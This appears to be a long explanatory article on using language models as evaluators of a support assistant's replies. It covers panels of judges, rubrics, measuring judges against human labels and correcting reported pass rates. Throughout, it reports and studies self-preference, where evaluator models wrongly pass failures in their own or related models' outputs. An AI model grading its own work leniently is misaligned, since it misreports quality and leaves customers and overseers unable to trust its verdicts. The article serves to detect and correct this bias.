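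The four-vote threshold is specific to these evaluators and this task, and Jain and colleagues needed the human labels to find it. They reduced the worst error further, to 1.2 points, by using the human labels for five of the models to estimate each evaluator's TPR and TNR, then correcting the average with those estimates. This method assumes that an evaluator's rates are the same whichever model wrote the output, which is not true of an evaluator with self-preference.

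### When another evaluator is worth adding

Large panels of newer models also provide few effective votes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (September 2026), Li, Yu and Li tested 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the three datasets Kohli used. The panel was worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine models. By the formula, the models' average correlation was between 0.43 and 0.49, perhaps partly because the panel included up to five models from one developer.

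The result depends somewhat on what is measured. People often disagree about these items, so Li and colleagues also measured how closely the panel's split of votes matched the split among 100 people. By this measure, the 32 evaluators did as well as between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people would. Adding any number of similar models would raise that to at most 4.0.

Choosing panel members for their differences helped more than adding members. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate evaluators and replaced up to two of them. In every case, they found a more varied panel that was also 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. The models they removed ranked between 1st and 6th for individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strongest models made such similar errors that a weaker one added more information. But the researchers picked the best of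 thousands of panels and measured its accuracy on the same items they used to pick it, so some of the gain is probably luck.

Zhu and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop. Starting with no evaluators, the team adds whichever one most reduces the error on a set of human-labelled examples, and repeats this until the next gain falls below a chosen threshold. It then does the same for particular kinds of request. An evaluator that helps only with delivery questions, for instance, would grade only those. The researchers tested the rule with pools of five to seven evaluators, plus a cheap automatic check on some tasks:

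| Task | Best single evaluator | All evaluators | Panel chosen by the rule | Average evaluators used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading pairs of answers (LLMBar) | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 |
| Harmful responses (JailbreakBench) | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 2.3 |
| Reasoning in maths solutions | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 2.9 |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.0 |
| Hard maths problems (MATH-500) | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.7 |

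The rule chose fewer than four evaluators on average for every task, and only one for Chatbot Arena preferences. The full panel was the most accurate only on MATH-500. Calling every evaluator and learning a weight for each often produced better-calibrated predictions than the rule, but cost two to seven times as much.

The number of human labels also limits how complex the rule for combining votes can be. Seven evaluators that each return pass or fail can produce 128 patterns of votes. A team with 200 labels will see many of them once or never, so it can't reliably learn what each pattern means. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared learning a separate prediction for each pattern with simpler methods, such as a weighted average. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons. A team with few labels should therefore keep both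 the panel and the voting rule simple.

### Leaving out the generator's family

A panel that grades a GPT-4 assistant should not include GPT-4, another OpenAI model or a model trained on GPT-4's replies. Adding evaluators from other families reduces a related model's bias but does not remove it. *Who Judges Matters* found that models favoured their own family by an average of 6.7 percentage points, so one related evaluator among three would add about 2.2 points to an average score. In the same experiment, changing which families were on the panel altered 18.5% of the pairwise results, compared with a panel that included all four families equally.

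One biased vote can do more damage under a majority rule. Suppose a panel consists of GPT-4 and two of the unrelated evaluators from the correlated example, which each miss 20 of 100 wrong replies. Those two both miss the same reply in about 10 cases and disagree in about 19, so GPT-4's vote decides those 19. If GPT-4 passes 60% of them, the panel misses about 22 errors, compared with 20 for either unrelated evaluator alone and 14 for a panel of three unrelated evaluators. A veto rule prevents this because a pass from GPT-4 can't override a fail from another member.

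Ullah and Serwadda compared panels with and without the generator. The strongest models seemed to do well when they helped judge their own queries, while Code Llama 34B couldn't tell its correct queries from its incorrect ones. This is weak evidence for including a strong generator in its own panel, because the strongest models got almost every query right, so their judgement was tested on very few incorrect ones.

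Benchmarks often can't exclude every evaluator related to a model being tested, because they cover models from all the main developers. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of multilingual ability, uses small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as evaluators and also ranks models from all three. It compared each evaluator's scores with the average of the other two and found a small self-preference, mostly in Google's model. A company evaluating a single assistant can avoid this overlap more easily by choosing evaluators from three other families.

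Leaving out the family does little about shared errors and may remove the most accurate evaluator available. To check whether a related model is biased enough to exclude, the shop can run the earlier test on replies from two model families, using the rest of the panel as the unrelated baseline. The baseline must not include the model being tested. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) explains that including it pulls the baseline towards that model's score and makes the bias look smaller, by a fifth on a panel of five. On a panel of three, a real bias of 6 points would appear as 4.

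## Tests of rubrics and other ways of splitting a judgement

A panel has more evaluators answer the same question. A shop can also keep one evaluator and ask it narrower questions. If the shop asks GPT-4 "Is this a good support reply?", the model can answer from a general impression, which favors a polite reply in its own style. A general impression has less influence on the answer if the shop asks "Does this reply promise a refund that the policy rules out?"

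The halo effect is the spread of a general impression into separate ratings, and psychologists have documented it in human raters since 1920. It is a common reason for judging criteria separately, and the one *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives for doing so in its main tests. It is less clear that models are especially prone to it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo in the scoring of two sets of essays. On the first set, the models' median was 0.19, and the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the models' median was 0.37, and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. These values changed a lot with the statistical set-up, and the researchers consider the question unresolved.

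### A rubric for the kettle reply

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, has useful rules for writing criteria. Each one should be clear, test exactly one thing, be measurable, and not depend on the other criteria. "Handles the refund correctly and politely" breaks the second rule. For the support assistant, a rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Who checks it | What the check needs |
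|---|---|---|
| Any order number in the reply is the customer's | Code | The order record |
| Any refund period in the reply matches the policy | A model | The policy clause |
| The reply promises only remedies open to this customer | A model and code | The policy clause and the purchase date |
| The reply says what happens next | A model | The conversation |
| The tone suits the complaint | A model, checked against people | The conversation |

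Code should check any criterion that has an exact answer, partly because models are poor at checking these. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested evaluators on single criteria taken from instruction-following benchmarks. GPT-4o was right 68.7% of the time about limits on quantity and 61.3% of the time about whether things came in the required order, both of which a few lines of code can often check.

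The refund period is harder to check with code. The kettle reply says the money will arrive within five days, so a program that searched for a number of days would compare that five with the policy's 30 and raise a false alarm. A model can distinguish the refund period from the time the money takes to arrive.

The shop can split the third criterion further. Code calculates that the customer bought the kettle 40 days ago and records that a refund is no longer available. The evaluator, GPT-4, answers only whether the reply promises a refund, and code checks that answer against the record. GPT-4 then doesn't have to interpret the policy, at least for this clause. This extends the approach of Liu and colleagues. Their evaluator missed far fewer errors when it had a short statement of what the reply should provide.

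A narrow question about tone, however, is still a question of taste, so an evaluator that favours its own way of apologising will probably still favour it when asked only about tone.

### Self-preference where every criterion has a right answer

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins tested whether rubrics remove self-preference. Twelve models from five families (Gemma, Llama, Qwen, OpenAI's and Claude) all produced outputs and then graded one another's. The study used three benchmarks:

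- **IFEval** has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as "no commas".
- **LiveCodeBench** has programming problems, and the criteria are tests that the code should pass.
- **HealthBench** has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria, many of them subjective.

The researchers looked only at criteria that an output really fails, and counted how many of those the evaluator wrongly passed. This share is 1 − TNR. They then compared the evaluator's leniency towards itself with its leniency towards others:

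ratio = share wrongly passed on its own output ÷ average share wrongly passed on unrelated models' output

A ratio of 1 means that the evaluator is equally lenient towards both. The bottom half leaves out models from the evaluator's own family. These are some of the results:

| Evaluator and benchmark | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
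| Gemma 3 27B, IFEval | 94 of 99 (94.9%) | 87.6% | 1.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, IFEval | 23 of 64 (35.9%) | 36.6% | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3 235B, IFEval | 52 of 65 (80.0%) | 61.7% | 1.30 |
| GPT-5, IFEval | 7 of 32 (21.9%) | 14.9% | 1.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, LiveCodeBench | 253 of 853 (29.7%) | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 128 of 337 (38.0%) | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-5, HealthBench | 998 of 12,054 (8.3%) | 5.4% | 1.54 |

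On IFEval, nine of the twelve ratios were between 0.98 and 1.15. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but it failed only 32 criteria, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53, so it may have had no bias. The evidence of bias is stronger for Qwen 3 235B, whose interval runs from 1.11 to 1.48.

An evaluator with a ratio close to 1 can still be inaccurate. Gemma passed almost every failed criterion, whichever model had written the output. This also limited how much bias its ratio could show. Gemma wrongly passed 87.6% of other models' failures, so passing every one of its own would have given a ratio of only 1.14.

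The ratio can rise even when an evaluator becomes more accurate. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded with low reasoning effort instead of its default setting, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, and its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56. A team that looked only at the ratio would have chosen the default setting, which was less accurate.

### A ratio of 20 with 97% accuracy

GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on LiveCodeBench, despite the ratio of 20.15. It wrongly passed 128 failures in its own code, but these were only about 0.2% of its roughly 70,000 verdicts, so catching them all would hardly have raised its accuracy.

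Even a separate accuracy figure for GPT-5's verdicts on its own code could have looked fine. Its programs passed 94% of their tests, so there were few failures to miss, and the 128 it missed were roughly 2% of those verdicts. But they were 38% of the failures, which matters to anyone relying on GPT-5 to find them.

GPT-5's ratio is also high in large part because it was strict with other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed 29.7% of its own failures, a little below GPT-5's rate, but its ratio was only 1.78 because it was also lenient towards unrelated models.

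Some of GPT-5's failures were probably harder to spot than other models'. About 65% of them came from programs on which the twelve evaluators together were less than 70% accurate, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B (an open OpenAI model) and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Each figure is based on fewer than 250 tests, but the gap is still large.

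The remaining effect could be favouritism or shared errors. Both would predict that GPT-5 is also far too lenient with GPT-oss-120B, as it was, with a ratio of 11.9.

In practice, no one needs a model to decide whether code passes a test, since they can run the test. The researchers chose such criteria because the right verdicts are known. The results still give teams reason to doubt that a precise rubric will make GPT-4 a fair judge of its own replies.

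### Medical answers without a marking key

HealthBench is closer to customer support, because people wrote its criteria for open-ended conversations and no program can check them. Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models, one from each family, in place of right answers.

To measure how self-preference changes a model's overall score, the study took the score each evaluator gave a model, subtracted the score based on the majority verdicts, and then removed the evaluator's average leniency. By this measure, Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points out of 100, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself 1.5. Llama 4 Maverick was almost neutral at −0.2.

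The bonus would not have changed the winner, because GPT-5 scored 71.2 by the majority verdicts, 8 points ahead of second-place GPT-oss-120B. But the next three models were within 4.4 points of one another, so a bonus of that size for one of them could have changed their order.

Cases where GPT-5 was right and the majority was wrong seem unlikely to explain the whole effect, because GPT-5 was no better than the other large evaluators on HealthBench's own test of evaluators. It had a balanced F1 score of 0.64, and the four others reported had scores of 0.61 to 0.68. Comparing GPT-5 only with models of similar quality lowered its ratio from 1.54 to 1.38. The majority also included a related model, and excluding that model raised the ratio to 1.67.

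A second medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found that a rubric made almost no difference to how much evaluators favored their own answers. Evaluators gave their own answers an average advantage of 1.22 places when they scored every answer on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, before ranking them. On a random 100 of the questions, they ranked the answers without being given criteria, and the advantage was 1.26 places.

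But the evaluators in that study could score the five criteria and then rank the answers by general impression anyway. The shop can prevent this by using a fixed rule to compute the overall verdict from the marks, rather than asking the evaluator for one. For example, a reply fails if it breaks any of the first three criteria in the support rubric, while breaking either of the last two only lowers its score.

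### Pairwise comparison, whole rubrics and single criteria

Pombal and colleagues also compared evaluation formats on IFEval with their nine open-weight evaluators. The formats were pairwise comparison, direct scoring (as the fraction of criteria met, such as 2/3), marking a whole rubric in one call, and marking each criterion in a separate call. The evaluators saw the same criteria in every format.

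Pairwise comparison produced clearly more self-preference than direct scoring or the rubric, which produced about the same amount. This suggests that much of a rubric's advantage comes from not comparing the evaluator's own output directly with another model's.

Asking about one criterion at a time led to slightly more self-preference than asking about all of them together, the opposite of what you'd expect from the halo effect. The researchers suggest that a narrow question may make it easier to explain away a failure, but they didn't test this.

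When evaluators marked one criterion at a time and overrated their own losing output, 88% to 98% of these errors were false ties with the better output, depending on the evaluator. A shop that compares two versions of its assistant this way is therefore more likely to miss an improvement than to pick the worse version.

Separate calls have a better record on accuracy. Pan and colleagues measured balanced accuracy for two evaluators, with and without written reasoning before the verdict:

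| Evaluator | All criteria in one call | One criterion per call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, no reasoning | 61.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, with reasoning | 69.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1, no reasoning | 63.4% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4.1, with reasoning | 70.4% | 82.2% |

The way the researchers built this benchmark probably exaggerates the difference. They had four models mark whole rubrics and kept only the criteria on which those models disagreed, so the test consists of cases that are hard to judge in one call. Many of the "correct" labels came from the same four models judging one criterion at a time. People who checked 160 labels agreed with 85% of them.

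Evaluators also agreed more closely when they reasoned about each criterion in a separate call. Three evaluators' scores for the same model's responses ranged from 62% to 74% with this method, compared with 55% to 80% when they marked whole rubrics without reasoning.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested its LLM evaluators on human-labelled data, both with one call for all criteria and with a separate call for each criterion. Its main conclusions were the same either way. Separate calls multiplied the number of requests by the number of criteria but raised the cost by much less.

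For the shop, gaining even a few points of accuracy would matter more than a slight increase in self-preference. A reasonable compromise is to ask about the promised remedy in its own call, because a mistake there would do the most harm, and to ask about the next step and the tone together in another.

Neither format removes shared errors. In the same study, LLM evaluators repeated 96% of the mistakes that the classifier Jev made with the most confidence. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, they would have repeated about half.

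### A committee marking the same rubric

Pombal and colleagues also had the largest evaluator from each of the five families vote on every criterion as a committee. The table shows the results on LiveCodeBench. The last column compares the committee's leniency towards each member's code with its leniency towards unrelated models' code.

| Member | Ratio when it grades alone | Committee's ratio for that member's code |
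|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |

The committee reduced the ratio for every member except Qwen, whose change could have been due to chance. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but none of the changes on that benchmark was large enough to rule out chance.

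The committee's remaining leniency towards GPT-5 is probably not all favouritism. The committee passes a failed test only if at least three of its five members do, so at least two other models made the same mistake as GPT-5. The same committee had a ratio of 0.41 for Gemma's code, which suggests that Gemma's failures were easy to see and GPT-5's were hard. On that reading, GPT-5's ratio of 20 is roughly a factor of four from the difficulty of its failures multiplied by a factor of five from GPT-5 as an evaluator. The split is rough because GPT-5 also had a vote on the committee.

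Across all 2,497 possible committees of two to six evaluators, those with more accurate members had higher average ratios, while the number of model families made little difference. This analysis averaged the members' individual ratios, so it doesn't show that those committees' verdicts are more biased. The finding fits the pattern that accurate evaluators have higher ratios because they are much stricter with other models' outputs.

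### Choosing between answers on five qualities

Yang and colleagues, who ran the equal-quality test, got a more encouraging result from splitting a judgement. They prompted the evaluator to choose between two answers on each of relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before making a final choice. They tested this on LongCat-Flash-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B, which all had a strong bias in their own favour. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average.

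LongCat accounts for most of the 31.5% average reduction. Its bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09, so the other three models' bias can have fallen by only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers averaged. Yang and colleagues call the reductions statistically significant, but for those three models they are about 0.02 to 0.04, close to the typical standard error of 0.022 for these scores.

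Yang and colleagues describe the baseline as scoring each answer separately from 0 to 10 on the five qualities, but its figures, including LongCat's 0.307, are identical to those from their plain pairwise test, in which the evaluator names the better answer with a single letter. The 31.5% is therefore almost certainly a difference between two kinds of pairwise comparison, and it doesn't show that pairwise comparison is fairer than separate scoring.

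The new prompt also splits the judgement less than it seems to. Yang and colleagues describe a majority vote over the five qualities, but the prompt calls for a final decision "based on overall quality" and allows only one letter as output. The evaluator never writes down a choice for each quality, so nobody can count the choices or check that it made them.

Accuracy apparently didn't suffer, though the evidence is thin. The researchers report, without giving figures, that the models' ability to pick the clearly better answer stayed "comparable". They checked only pairs with a large gap in quality, so they could easily have missed a loss of accuracy on closer pairs.

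This result is compatible with the less encouraging ones because the two teams changed different things. Yang and colleagues' plain prompt named no criteria, so their remedy added some. Pombal and colleagues gave the evaluator the same criteria in every format and varied only how it applied them. Naming the criteria can help even if asking about them one by one adds nothing.

The two studies also looked at different kinds of verdict. Choosing between two equally good answers is a matter of taste, and a list of qualities can shift an evaluator's attention away from style. A verdict on whether an output fails a criterion is either right or wrong, and naming the criterion won't help an evaluator that can't detect the failure. Yang and colleagues also used pairwise comparison, where there is more self-preference to remove, and tested four models they had chosen for their strong bias.

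A team that has to use pairwise comparison could try the five-quality prompt, since it costs little. The team should have the model write out its five choices, then use code to count them.

### Which criteria are most exposed

Pombal and colleagues analysed about 212,000 verdicts on HealthBench to find out which criteria attract the most self-preference. They estimated how much each feature of a criterion adds to an evaluator's leniency towards its own answers specifically. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature adds nothing, and 2 means it doubles the odds that the evaluator wrongly favours its own answer.

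| Feature of the criterion | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theme: communication | 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
| Theme: emergency referrals | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Theme: global health | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Theme: complex responses | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Negative wording | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |
| Quality graded: communication | 0.97 | 0.83 to 1.13 |

Communication appears twice because HealthBench classifies criteria both by theme and by the quality they grade. The communication theme has the largest estimate, but its interval is so wide that the true effect could be slight or very large. Criteria that grade the quality of communication showed no effect. These results are therefore weak evidence that the shop's tone criterion is more exposed than its others. The researchers also say that the approximation they used makes the intervals somewhat too narrow.

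A negatively worded criterion describes something bad, such as "promises a refund that the policy rules out", and a reply that meets it loses marks. A lenient evaluator marks such a criterion as not met. The effect on self-preference is small, about 8%. A better reason to avoid such wording is that it is confusing. The HealthBench prompt needs two worked examples to explain that a good answer should get a "false". The shop can instead write "promises only remedies that the policy allows".

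Disagreement between evaluators can also help identify criteria exposed to self-preference. On IFEval, self-preference fell when Pombal and colleagues dropped the criteria on which evaluators often disagreed. The shop could have a second model mark a sample of replies with the same rubric and see where the verdicts differ. It shouldn't simply delete the criteria on which the models disagree, because the check on refunds might be among them. It could reword them, add the missing policy clause or have a person judge them.

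## Measuring an evaluator against human labels

A new rubric, a panel or a different model may help the shop catch more errors, but it can only find out by comparing the evaluator's verdicts with people's. The steps are the same for any evaluator:

1. Collect replies that the assistant really sent. Yan, in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, warns that invented defects tend to be either too exaggerated or too subtle, so an evaluator tuned on them may miss real ones.
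2. Draw a random sample, then add extra replies that look likely to be wrong, such as those that led to a complaint. At an error rate of 10%, the shop would need about 500 random replies to find 50 wrong ones.
3. Have people mark each reply as acceptable or wrong, without seeing the evaluator's verdict or which model wrote the reply, since either could sway them.
4. Use one part of the labelled replies to improve the evaluator's prompt.
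5. Run the finished evaluator on the rest and calculate its TPR and TNR.

A procedure by Hamel Husain of hamel.dev, listed on SkillsMP, holds back 40% of the labels for the last step and uses them only once. If the team changed the prompt after seeing those results, it would be fitting the prompt to the test, and the measured rates would be too high.

In the fourth step, an unbalanced set of labelled examples in the evaluator's prompt can distort the results. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and varied only the mix of "yes" and "no" examples in the prompt. Mostly "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, without improving agreement with people. Mostly "no" examples had no comparable effect. If the shop picked its examples at random, about nine in ten would be passes, so it should choose equal numbers of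 passes and fails.

### Choosing suspected failures

The quickest way to find wrong replies is to label the ones the evaluator marked as wrong. Yan recommends this for building a balanced set of labels, but it makes the evaluator look better than it is, because the errors the evaluator missed are all among the replies it passed.

In the 1,000-reply example, the unrelated evaluator failed 125 replies, 80 of them wrong, and passed 875, 20 of them wrong, so its true TNR is 80%. Suppose people label all 125 failed replies and a random 125 of the passed ones. The passed sample should contain about 3 wrong replies, so the evaluator would appear to have caught 80 of about 83 wrong replies, a TNR of 96%.

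Weighting removes this bias. Each labelled pass stands for seven passes, so the 3 missed errors count as 21, and the TNR becomes 80/101, or 79%. But the estimate now depends on very few replies. If the sample contained 1 missed error instead of 3, the TNR would be 92%, and with 6 it would be 66%.

It is safer to choose suspected failures by signs that don't depend on the evaluator under test, such as complaints, transfers to a human agent or verdicts from another model. These signs also catch some kinds of error more often than others. Customers rarely complain about a promise they don't yet know is false, so the shop still needs the random sample and the weights.

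### How many wrong replies to label

The precision of the TNR depends on the number of wrong replies in the test, however many good ones there are. These are 95% intervals for the two evaluators in the example, assuming that the shop chose the replies without regard to their verdicts:

| Wrong replies in the test | Evaluator catches 80% | Evaluator catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 17% to 69% |
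| 20 | 58% to 92% | 22% to 61% |
| 30 | 63% to 90% | 25% to 58% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 28% to 54% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 31% to 50% |

With ten wrong replies, the shop couldn't reliably tell these two evaluators apart. Thirty are enough to detect a difference this large, and 50 give a usable estimate. Even 100 wouldn't separate an evaluator that catches 80% from one that catches 75%.

Husain's target of 30 to 50 examples of each kind includes both the replies used for tuning and those used for the final test. The final test would therefore contain about 14 to 24 wrong replies, which is somewhat low.

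An evaluator can meet a fixed pass mark on a small sample even if its actual rate is below the mark. The tool described in Drupal's *Trusting your judges* labels an evaluator as trusted when its true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) both reach 90%. An evaluator that catches 27 of 30 wrong replies meets the TNR requirement, but its actual TNR could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%.

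### Correcting the reported pass rate

Once the shop knows both rates, it can work back from the evaluator's pass rate to the true one. The replies an evaluator passes are the good ones it recognises plus the wrong ones it misses:

reported rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to LLM evaluators. In the example, both evaluators have a TPR of 0.95:

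| | Unrelated evaluator | GPT-4 grading itself |
|---|---|---|
| Reported pass rate | 87.5% | 91.5% |
| TNR | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Calculation | (0.875 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 | (0.915 + 0.40 − 1) / 0.35 |
| Corrected pass rate | 90% | 90% |

Both corrected figures are right, but GPT-4's is less precise because dividing by 0.35 magnifies random variation more than dividing by 0.75 does. Even if the shop knew the TPR and TNR exactly, 1,000 replies would give a margin of error of 2.7 points with the unrelated evaluator and 4.9 points with GPT-4. GPT-4 would have to grade about 3.3 times as many replies to match the unrelated evaluator's precision. The correction also doesn't help the customers who received the 60 wrong replies that GPT-4 passed.

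The shop has to estimate both rates, and the TPR matters more for the corrected average because most replies are good. With the unrelated evaluator, a one-point error in the TPR moves the corrected average by 1.2 points, while a one-point error in the TNR moves it by only 0.13. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the best mix of labels for estimating the average as about four or five good replies for every wrong one. A shop that mainly wants to know how many errors get through needs a larger share of wrong replies in the mix.

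If people have labelled a random sample, their labels already give an estimate of the pass rate, and the formula can make it worse. PPI++ refines the earlier method of subtracting the evaluator's bias by adding a weight, λ, which is smaller for a less accurate evaluator:

estimate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (evaluator's rate on all replies − evaluator's rate on the sample)

Here λ would be about 0.62 for the unrelated evaluator and 0.41 for GPT-4. With 200 random labels and an unlimited number of evaluator verdicts, the approximate margins of error are:

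| Method | Unrelated evaluator | GPT-4 grading itself |
|---|---|---|
| People's labels alone | 4.2 points | 4.2 points |
| Correction formula | 4.5 points | 10.2 points |
| PPI++ | 3.0 points | 3.9 points |

Real evaluators have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues tested seven evaluators on votes from Chatbot Arena and found that, for each one, human labels alone would be more precise than the correction formula. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, the formula was already more precise than human labels alone with GPT-4.1 mini as the evaluator.

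The formula is useful when the labelled replies aren't a random sample of current ones. The shop may have added suspected failures to the labelled set, or it may want to apply last month's labels to this week's replies. Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays unbiased when the share of good replies changes, as long as the TPR and TNR stay the same.

No correction can help if the check passes everything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, its automatic check passed all of them, but people confirmed 23 defects. That gives a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

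The evaluator model had detected many of the problems. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but its rubric covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. Of 114 notes about order confirmations or cart contents, it filed 113 under tone of voice. The check then did not use the rubric, and failed a conversation only if the software broke down or violated a fixed rule. A team should therefore measure TPR and TNR on the verdict that decides what happens to a reply, because even a good evaluator is no use if its findings don't affect that verdict.

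### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Many teams report only how often the evaluator agrees with people. When most replies are good, an evaluator can score well on this measure by passing everything. In the study of programming feedback by Jain and colleagues, about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so an evaluator that passed every comment would have scored about 92.5%.

Cohen's kappa (κ) adjusts for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them says "pass":

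κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. People pass 90% of the shop's replies and the unrelated evaluator passes 87.5%, so by chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 80% of them. They actually agree on 93.5%, so κ is (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.675.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people | κ | Mean of TPR and TNR |
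|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated evaluator | 93.5% | 0.675 | 0.875 |
| GPT-4 grading itself | 89.5% | 0.375 | 0.675 |
| Passes every reply unread | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |

GPT-4 scores slightly lower on raw agreement than an evaluator that doesn't read the replies. The other two measures rank the three evaluators in a sensible order.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 evaluators with people on MT-Bench, where the evaluator picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. Raw agreement was between 79% and 85%, but κ was only between 0.38 and 0.51. The drop from raw agreement to κ ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 points across the evaluators, including models from 2026.

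Chance probably explains only a small part of that drop. The paper puts chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third. At that rate, the best evaluator's 84.9% agreement would give a κ of about 0.77, rather than the reported 0.51. The agreement figures leave out every pair that people called a tie, while κ appears to include them, and evaluators seem to handle ties badly. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that people also score low on this test. They agreed with one another 82.7% of the time, but scored only 0.478 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to κ. The low κ values therefore reflect the difficulty of the task as much as the quality of the evaluators.

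A good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest κ of the 21 models on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Getting the same verdict on repeated runs isn't evidence of accuracy either. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent from run to run but had the strongest position bias of all the models.

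κ also depends on how common errors are. If only 1% of the shop's replies were wrong, the unrelated evaluator's κ would fall from 0.675 to about 0.22, even with the same TPR and TNR. In *AdversaBench* (2026), two evaluators agreed 87% of the time but had a κ of −0.05, because both failed nearly every answer.

For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing evaluators by the mean of TPR and TNR, which doesn't change with the error rate. They describe two evaluators that looked for violations in 1,000 outputs, 83 of which contained one:

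| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Agreement with the correct labels | 85% | 90% |
| κ (from the published counts) | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Mean of TPR and TNR | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Collot and colleagues prefer A because it preserves more of any real difference between two models. But A's verdicts also vary more, so with the rates known, A would need only about 2% fewer outputs than B for the same precision. If the evaluator is used to block replies, the choice depends on whether catching 16 more violations is worth 64 more false alarms. A team should report the TPR and TNR separately so that readers can make that choice.

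Uncorrected scores are unsafe for comparing two versions of an assistant, even when agreement is very high. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that evaluators with agreement scores of 0.90 could often report a difference where there was none. One reason is that even a few errors can create a false difference if they all favour the same version, as they do under self-preference.

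### Arize's test of an agent

Human scores can also show whether an evaluator favours outputs from its own model. *Should I Use the Same LLM for My Eval as My Agent?* describes such a test by Arize, which sells evaluation tools and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Arize built a film recommendation agent on each of four models, gave each agent the same 50 questions, and had all four models and human annotators grade the results as good, partial or bad.

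All four models scored their own agent above the average of the other three. Arize then compared the scores with people's. The "people" column here follows from the published figures, which imply human scores of 71% for the GPT-4.1 agent, 73% for Claude, 72% for Qwen and 41% for Gemini:

| Evaluator | Its own agent's lead over the others, by its own scores | The same lead, by people's scores | Difference |
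|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +9.4 points | +9.0 | +0.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +4.3 | +11.7 | −7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +6.1 | −31.0 | +37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.7 | +10.3 | −5.7 |

(Rounding accounts for small mismatches.)

Three of the agents deserved to score above their rivals' average, because that average included the weak Gemini agent. Only Gemini inflated its own agent's score. Claude and Qwen gave their own agents a smaller lead than people did.

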